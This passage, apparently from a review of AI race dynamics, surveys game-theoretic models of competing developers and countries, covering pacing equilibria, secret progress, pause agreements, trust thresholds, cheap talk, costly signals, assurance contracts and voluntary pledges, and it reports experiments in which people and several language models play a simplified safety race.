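Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choices depend only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold, and they find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same as in the comparison above. A firm that races from a level start gets at least the joint racing payoff, because a slower rival only increases its lead. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm would break away, and lasting restraint is impossible. At or above the cutoff, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium.

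Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but gains from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth without that gain, so it will slow down only if the hazard exceeds the higher cutoff. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, which is the harm a firm suffers from its rival's extra speed.

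With the same numbers as before, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would have the same value as it does under the rising one.

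In the middle range, the firms face the same problem as in an assurance game. Both prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm on the threshold has a small lead. If it races from the start, its profits are worth 0.345. If it slows down, they are worth 0.370 if the rival catches up and then slows down too, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race again once they are level. The leader therefore risks losing 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, but it would still race if it were sure that the rival would.

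Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because firms then have to give up less speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the constant-hazard example, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes the only equilibrium even at a hazard of 0.3. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Greater patience does too if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race then come late and patient firms give them more weight.

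However, safety research alone may not end a race. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms could also base their choices on past behaviour, as in a grim trigger, where they pace until one of them races and then all race permanently. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible and can sustain pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. That condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so in this model a grim trigger does not make pacing possible at any lower level of danger.

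Cooperation between firms does not always mean safety either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if two firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but the technology runs ahead of safety and exposes them to disaster.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Rivals usually learn about a new model when a company releases it, by which time the company may have used it internally for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival cannot see the system, and the system brings neither profit nor danger.

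A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing moves at speed 1 instead of *g* until its rival finds out and starts racing too. By then, the firm is ahead by (1 − *g*) times the lag. The rival cannot close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

For hazards between the two cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. In the constant-hazard example, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9, so firms that see more danger can tolerate more secrecy. Pacing fails at any lag below the lower cutoff, but it can survive at any lag above the upper cutoff because the danger alone is enough to deter a firm from breaking away.

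Joint racing also remains possible at every lag, even when the hazard is high. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make the world safer by slowing down, since the rival still determines how far AI runs ahead of safety. (This version of the model uses a weaker test for equilibrium, which does not ask whether a firm that had already pulled ahead would keep racing.)

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators. Their model may understate the need for such commitments because it assumes a system is harmless until its release. If a system could escape or cause damage during internal use, it would create a danger that the rival could neither see nor respond to.

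An earlier model shows a second problem with slow information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at full speed until they decide to stop, and that can never restart. Disaster comes from developing new technology, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and will then prefer to stop too.

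If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival may be left behind for a long time while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Faster news does not always help, because a firm then also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, more transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. Fudenberg and Koh find that a further increase restores it, because a firm that stops first then knows that its rival will follow quickly. Partial transparency could thus be worse than either less or more transparency.

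### Three companies and a shared hazard

Unlike the models above, which show when restraint is possible, Gan's model of three companies estimates how much faster companies race than they would under a common rule. Its scenario begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, another 5 per cent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

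Using powerful models and training stronger ones are both dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and accumulates over time, so a company that moves more slowly has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. But moving slowly also means the company spends more time exposed to the models it already has.

Gan measures the net benefit as the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. A company accepts another month only if this benefit is larger than a hurdle, which depends on who makes the decision and what they stand to lose:

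- Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies, the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later. The hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month.
- If each company decides alone but speed does not affect who wins the market, it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates. A month of delay must therefore bring three times the benefit, and the hurdle rises to 0.75 per cent.
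- In a full race, delay also lowers a company's odds of winning the prize for commercial leadership. That adds 7.5 percentage points, for a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for first place | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

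Competition for first place and companies' disregard for one another's losses reinforce each other, and either alone produces a much weaker race than the two together. If companies took into account all the risk from their own research but still competed for the prize, they would use 3.1 per cent of their computing power for capability research, with a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The common rule in this model nearly halts capability research. Progress continues mainly because the companies' computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the dangerous period by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent. This modest slowdown achieves less than half as much as the full rule.

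The size of the gap depends heavily on the inputs. If a race at full speed carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large role in the hurdle follows mostly from this assumption.

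If one company alone cuts its share to the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because at the agreed share each would gain by speeding up again.

Devoting more resources to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe, but companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. If all three companies had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, they would raise the share for capability research to 75 per cent by taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

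### Why an agreement may weaken with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause AI capability research. Either can resume it in secret. If the follower does so at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to find out and respond.

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project could move faster the later it began. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The time available to respond to cheating has halved, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

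In Gan's model, countries face a prisoner's dilemma in each review period. Each gets 2.5 if both show restraint and 1 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and the race payoff of 1 if it is. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 32 per cent, the point at which the expected payoff from cheating (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is about the same as the payoff from restraint. Deterrence can therefore work without near-certain detection, although at that minimum a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

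As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement, and voluntary cooperation is no longer possible. Cooperation could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement could not start if it cost twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the timings are not forecasts. The decline has a more general cause, which is that a pause becomes easier to break if it limits research but not the growth of computing power.

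### Where the models disagree

The models rest on different assumptions about what players can choose and when they can respond.

| Model | What players choose | Source of the danger | Can they respond to a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated game | Race or pace in each round | A fixed cost if AGI arrives while anyone is racing | Yes, in the next round |
| Fudenberg and Koh, safety threshold | Any speed at any moment | Capability above the threshold | Yes, immediately or after a fixed lag |
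| Gan, three companies | One research share for the whole period | Using powerful models and training stronger ones | No |
| Gan, two countries | Comply or advance in secret | Countries that keep advancing | Yes, if monitoring finds cheating in time |

The models disagree most sharply over whether companies can slow down without an outside authority. Fudenberg and Koh find that they can, if the danger is large enough and each can see what the other is doing. In Gan's model of three companies, a voluntary slowdown collapses, mainly because the companies fix their research shares at the start and so cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results. The model is therefore weak evidence that every voluntary pledge on speed must fail, but better evidence that such pledges fail when companies cannot observe each other or cannot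 change course quickly.

The two models also differ on the effect of safety research. In the threshold model, faster progress in safety makes pacing more likely because it raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger. In Gan's model, no speed is free of danger, and better safety research encourages companies to speed up. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Racing companies would then speed up, raising the chance to 66 per cent, still below the original 75.

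The models also differ in whether the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead brings higher profits for as long as both firms survive but never settles the competition, so a firm always has future profits to protect. In RAND's repeated game, AGI ends the competition, and cooperation becomes harder as AGI's arrival becomes more likely. Mutual restraint is therefore easier to sustain among executives who expect AI to keep improving for decades than among those who expect the next few years to decide the race.

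## How much trust a promise to slow down requires

In an assurance game, a developer wants to pace only if it trusts its rival to pace too. How much trust it needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this level of trust, but it follows from their payoffs for two countries that each choose once between racing and pacing.

### The trust threshold

Suppose a country thinks its rival will pace with probability *q*. As before, racing gives it better odds of coming first, worth *k* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) whatever the rival does, but adds the shared risk cost *c* only if the rival paces. Racing therefore gains *k* for certain and costs *c* with probability *q*. Pacing is at least as good if *qc* ≥ *k*, or

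*q* ≥ *k*/*c*.

The right side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a country's own best choice. With *k* = 1.6, as in the earlier examples, it takes these values:

| Shared risk cost (*c*) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160%, so no amount of trust is enough |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 20% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The other rows are assurance games, and in these a country needs less trust as the race becomes more dangerous. It also needs less trust if the first-mover advantage is smaller. If that advantage fell from 8 to 4, the threshold at *c* = 2 would drop from 80 to 40 per cent.

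The rival's own view of the danger limits how far a country can trust it. A rival that puts *c* at 1 will race even if it has promised to slow down. A country that sees a 30 per cent chance of facing such a rival cannot put *q* above 70 per cent, which is too low to justify slowing down if its own estimate of *c* is 2.

With four developers, each has three rivals. Suppose one racer is enough to cause the full harm, the threshold is still 80 per cent, and the rivals decide independently. A developer then needs about 93 per cent trust in each rival, because 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.8. If it trusts each one only 80 per cent, the chance that all three hold back is 51 per cent.

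This calculation is rough. A race among four would have different odds and so a different *k*. Rivals that watch one another or answer to the same government do not decide independently, and if all three were certain to act alike, 80 per cent trust in each would be enough. The model also assumes equally matched players who know the payoffs and choose only once. Repetition can greatly lower the threshold. In the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round, a developer needs only a one in seven chance that its rival will follow the rule of pacing until the other races. The threshold is this low because a rival that cheats can exploit the developer for only one round, provided the developer notices the cheating.

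### What a bare promise can change

Economists call a promise cheap talk if it binds nobody and making it doesn't change the payoffs. Such a promise can work only by raising *q*. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

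In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is not credible on its own. The speaker would race even if the listener believed the promise, and wants the listener to slow down whether or not the speaker plans to do the same.

In an assurance game, the promise is self-committing, since a developer that expects its rival to pace wants to pace too. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise may convey no information. In the RAND model with *c* = 2, a developer that secretly plans to race gets 5.6 if its rival paces and 4 if its rival races, so it gains 1.6, which equals *k*, by persuading the rival to pace. An honest developer also gains if its rival believes it, so both have reason to make the same promise, and the rival cannot use it to tell them apart.

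Farrell and Rabin find this argument strong but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about cooperation. In their business example, a firm proposes to its only competitor that both cut output to raise prices. The firm would want its competitor to cut output even if the firm itself planned to cheat, so the proposal is not self-signalling. Competition law nevertheless discourages rivals from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experience supports the law.

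Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona. In most sessions, one player in each pair sent a written message stating their intended move. The assurance games had trust thresholds between 67 and 88 per cent.

| Game and order of play | Messages promising cooperation | Promises that matched the sender's move | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
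| Assurance game, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before move | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, move before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the assurance game, one unenforceable sentence was enough to get most pairs to cooperate, even though cooperating required high confidence in the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, people broke nine promises in ten. It also mattered whether players wrote their messages before or after choosing their moves. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection is strongest when speakers have already decided what to do. Someone who is still undecided may promise to cooperate, expect the other player to believe it, and then find that keeping the promise is in their own interest. A company that promises restraint after committing its chips and staff to its next model is more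 like the players who moved first and wrote their messages afterwards.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found less benefit from talk. Both players sent messages, as rival developers would. According to Charness, players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Cooperation reached 77 per cent in a game where a player who meant to defect had nothing to gain from the other's cooperation, which fits Aumann's argument. However, when Charness repeated the first game with a written message from only one player, cooperation rose to 90 per cent, so the payoffs cannot be the whole explanation.

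All these players could see which game they were in, but a developer cannot tell from a rival's statements whether the rival would rather slow down together or race ahead alone.

### Signals that a racing developer would not copy

A developer can also show its intentions by making a sacrifice that a rival planning to race would be unwilling to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of such costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd finds that reassurance can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

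In Kydd's model, a trustworthy player prefers slowing down together to exploiting a rival that slows down. An untrustworthy player prefers to exploit. Each knows its own type but not the other's. They play two rounds, and the stakes can differ between them. Both types lose equally if exploited, but only the untrustworthy type gives up something it wants by not exploiting the other player. If the first-round stakes are the right size, slowing down in that round can therefore show that a player is trustworthy.

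Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with simple payoffs. Pacing together is worth 2 to a trustworthy player and 1 to an untrustworthy one. Exploiting the other is worth 1 and 2 respectively. Racing together is worth 0 to both types, and being exploited costs either of them 1. In a single round, a trustworthy player needs at least 50 per cent trust to pace. Suppose trust is only 20 per cent, but the players begin with a round at half stakes and treat restraint in that round as proof of good intentions. Over both rounds, they then expect:

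| | Paces in the first round | Races in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy player | **0.2** | 0.1 |
| Untrustworthy player | 0.1 | **0.2** |

In the first round, the trustworthy player slows down and the untrustworthy one races, so each learns the other's type before the larger second round. If the first round had a fifth of the full stakes, an untrustworthy player would slow down too, giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. At full stakes, even a trustworthy player would not risk slowing down. With these payoffs, the first round separates the two types if its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of the second round's. At 10 per cent trust, the range is 20 to 25 per cent, so the first round's stakes must be lower and set more precisely.

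Some international relations scholars, known as offensive realists, doubt that states can find this range in practice. They argue that a gesture safe enough for a well-meaning state to make is usually also easy enough for a hostile one to fake. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, by randomly assigning them payoffs that made them trustworthy or untrustworthy. Trustworthy players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

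But the players cooperated much less than the theory predicts, especially when initial trust was low. When each player had only a one in three chance of being trustworthy, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Costly signals helped, but not enough to make up for low initial trust.

An AI developer can signal in several ways that it means to keep a promise to slow down. A signal is more convincing if it would hurt a company that meant to race much more than one that meant to slow down. A developer that delays a release but keeps using the model internally loses sales but can continue its research at full speed, so a racing company could easily do the same. A delay is more convincing if the developer also stops training.

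Giving up revenue makes a company's promise to slow down convincing if the company needs that money to train its next model. The promise is much less convincing from a company with rich backers, which could accept the loss to persuade its rivals to slow down.

Letting inspectors in may be the best way to distinguish a developer that is really pacing from one that is secretly racing. The pacing developer gives up some privacy and perhaps some trade secrets, while the racing one risks getting caught. This works only if inspectors can see the projects where racing would take place, since a racing company would willingly open the rest of its offices. Inspection is also less risky for a developer than slowing down first, because it can let inspectors in without falling behind.

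### Promises that depend on other promises

A developer can avoid the risk of slowing down alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if named others do so too. An *assurance contract* is a formal version that binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its target.

Signing a contract to slow down requires no trust if the contract binds only when both developers sign and a court can enforce it. A developer that signs when its rival refuses is then no worse off than if it had also refused. Without enforcement, each developer still has to judge whether the other will comply after signing, and the trust threshold applies to that judgment.

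Penalties lower the threshold. Suppose a developer that races while the other complies always pays a fine *f*. A developer that races then loses *c* + *f* with probability *q*, and the threshold falls to *k*/(*c* + *f*). With *c* = 1, a fine of 1 reduces the threshold from 160 to 80 per cent, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of 3 reduces it to 40 per cent.

A fine above 1.6 would also answer Aumann's objection. A developer that signed while planning to race would get 6.6 minus the fine if its rival complied, which is less than the 5 it would get with no agreement, so it would have no reason to make a false promise. Farrell and Rabin similarly argue that a proposal by their two firms to cut output becomes believable if a firm that cheats ends up sufficiently worse off than if both had kept competing.

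Much depends on the terms, including who has to sign. If only three of four developers must sign, each may hope to be the one that stays out and races against three slower rivals. In a model where one racer causes the full harm, the agreement would achieve little if one developer stayed out. Requiring all four to sign removes that temptation, but lets a single company that sees little danger block the agreement. A contract that names only today's leaders also wouldn't bind a company that catches up later. The contract could instead cover any company whose computing power passes a set level.

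The contract also needs a clear trigger. Two companies that each promise to slow down once the other has done so can both keep their word and never slow down. Several executives said in 2026 that they would slow down if the others did, but that statement includes no event that would oblige anyone to act. A contract can avoid this problem by tying the obligation to signatures and setting a common start date. It must also define slowing down in measurable terms, such as the computing power used for training, and specify when one company's breach releases the others.

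Somebody has to decide whether the conditions are met. If each signatory judges for itself, a company that wants to race again can accuse a rival of cheating, and the rival may be unable to prove its innocence. An outside verifier could settle such disputes.

An outside mediator could also help before anyone signs. Developers that all want an agreement may still disagree about its terms. The leader might prefer to freeze everyone's position, while a follower might want time to catch up. Farrell and Rabin warn that such arguments can use up much of the gain from cooperating. They add that a mediator can collect private information from each side and reveal only part of it, depending on what the other side has disclosed. Each developer could tell the mediator in confidence which limits it would accept, and the mediator would announce only those acceptable to all.

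### Models of voluntary pledges, rewards and sanctions

In a series of papers, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues study whether developers would adopt such pledges voluntarily. In their basic model, pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize, and each developer always develops safely or always unsafely. Safe development is slower and costs more, but unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's gains and harms nobody else. The developers belong to a larger population and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

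If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the results depend on the chance of disaster as follows:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Which strategy spreads? | Which is better for developers as a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle range presents a dilemma. Copying a rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not help here because the final prize is so much larger than the earnings along the way.

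In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers give up some of their own speed to influence others. They could slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment can make safety spread when the risk is moderate, but when the risk is low, it also suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group. In several scenarios, rewards encourage safety without that drawback.

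Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a pledge. Before each race, both developers can promise to be safe, and the pledge stands only if both agree. Anyone may refuse and develop unsafely without punishment. Only a developer that signs and then breaks its word faces a sanction, either from its partner or from an outside institution. The model has five strategies:

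- sign and keep the pledge, but never punish a cheat;
- sign, keep the pledge and punish cheats;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and develop unsafely;
- refuse to sign but develop safely anyway.

The pledge is conditional, because developers that keep it return to unsafe development whenever a partner refuses to sign. When the risk is low, more developers openly refuse to sign. In the lower part of the dilemma range, developers that keep their pledges and punish cheats do best, and at higher risks safe development spreads without any pledge. The pledge therefore produces more safety than punishment alone in the dilemma range, without discouraging fast development when the risk is low. The results are similar when an institution, rather than other developers, punishes cheats.

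The sanctions have to slow a cheating developer more than the developer punishing it. If they slow both equally, some developers that sign and then cheat survive. The model also assumes that partners notice every breach, which would be difficult if training runs were secret.

For frontier AI, the model's most important assumption is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. This is why letting companies refuse to sign does so little harm in the model. If one company's accident could harm everyone, as in the RAND model, a company that openly refused to sign would also endanger the others. Under the rules that Han and colleagues propose, the others could not punish it, and those that had made their restraint conditional would start racing too.

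## Experiments and simulations of AI races

Formal models show what players should do, given their beliefs and payoffs. To see what people do, researchers have paid volunteers to play a simplified race and asked officials and experts to act out a crisis. They have also had language models play the same kinds of game. No chief executive or head of government is known to have taken part, so the results are most useful for testing the formal models' assumptions.

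### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Pairs of strangers acted as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy".

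In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were level.

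Unsafe choices also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who was unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept the points earned along the way.

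Players received £2 for taking part and another £2 for every 100 points. An unsafe choice earned an extra 1.4 points, so choosing safely cost a player about 3 pence.

### From a single round to a whole race

Each round taken alone is a deadlock, in which two unsafe players score more than two safe ones. Over a whole race, however, mutual safety has the higher expected score once the maximum risk, *r*, passes about 13 per cent. In a race of average length, two players who are always safe tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe also tie, and each has an expected score of (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − *r*) = 68(1 − *r*).

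An always-unsafe player who meets an always-safe one wins the race and expects 121.6(1 − *r*), while the safe player gets 5.4. With these four payoffs, the game between two players who never change their behaviour depends on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
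| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, a range the experiment did not cover. Above 92 per cent, safety is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Players who can change their behaviour have a more tempting option, because one unsafe choice is enough to beat an always-safe opponent by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk and brings an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three versions that people played. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the other player's last choice.

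### What the players did

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 58 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was either 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

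The lack of any difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent is surprising. With the payoffs in the table, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe needs 68 per cent trust in the other player to choose safety when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent when it is 90 per cent. An evolutionary model of the experiment, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, also predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play at high risk. The model fits the players' behaviour only if it assumes that success has little influence on which strategies they copy and that they often choose at random.

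The higher figure at 10 per cent is weak evidence that people take more chances when the danger is small. The researchers added this version after seeing the earlier results, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for players' backgrounds and earlier events in the race.

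The other player's last choice was a better predictor of behaviour. If someone had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafely after the other player chose safely, their chance was roughly 70 per cent after the other player chose unsafely. People who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so later, though this link was weaker. The analysis was exploratory, and these associations may not be causal. But the tendency to copy the other player also appears in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which makes it more credible.

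Strategies such as the grim trigger rely on this reciprocity, but in the experiment it did not produce much safety, even though the players saw all of each other's choices. AI companies see much less of what their rivals are doing. However, the players could not talk to each other, and in Charness's assurance games a single written message was enough to get most pairs to cooperate.

The stakes were also tiny, so the 58 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often companies would cut corners. Executives must consider investors, regulators and their reputations, and a mistake could cost them far more than £2. Participants in the experiment bore the risk alone, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. A self-interested company has less reason to be careful when others bear part of the harm, but people who care about others may be more careful when strangers could be hurt.

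### Do players who fall behind take more risks?

The paper's title refers to its finding about position in the race. When both players had just acted safely, being further ahead made a player less likely to act unsafely. For example, if a player who was level had a 50 per cent chance of acting unsafely, a player one step ahead had about a 43 per cent chance.

This evidence is less solid than the title suggests. The result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out. It also depends on the player's own previous choice. If that choice was unsafe, the estimate changes direction, and being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. In simpler analyses that average over previous choices, players who were behind were no more likely to be unsafe. These comparisons are difficult because unsafe choices move players forward faster,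 so reckless players tend to be in the lead.

Formal models give some reason to expect those who are behind to take more risks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. This adds no danger in their model until the firm has caught up, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. Similarly, a player who loses in the experiment keeps all the points from unsafe choices and faces no setback, so someone who expects to lose gains nothing by being safe.

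With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the loser can earn more points than the winner. Suppose one player is always unsafe, while the other is safe only in the first round. In a nine-round race, the second player finishes half a step behind but earns 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8 because a setback is likely. If harm were shared, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the winner's accident would also harm the loser.

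In other models, including those by Armstrong and colleagues (when capabilities are public) and by Roussel and colleagues, players are most tempted to take risks when the race is close. The experiment's analysis could not test this because it assumed that each extra step of lead has the same effect.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. The table compares how often five of the models played unsafely with how often people did.

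| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Of the two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe in 22 per cent of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best policy for two players who are certain to act alike, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and much worse when the risk is high.

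GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but people responded mainly to the other player's last choice, which had little influence on GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of opening rounds from all the races and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while two patterns, both beginning with a safe round on each side, covered every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 5. A simulation that used copies of one model in place of people would therefore miss much of the variety in people's behaviour.

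The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the instructions, and varied it from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models received an instruction about the role and the people did not.

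Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies:

| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. This is a weak test of the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of companies. Each combination of model, group size and risk level also had only ten races.

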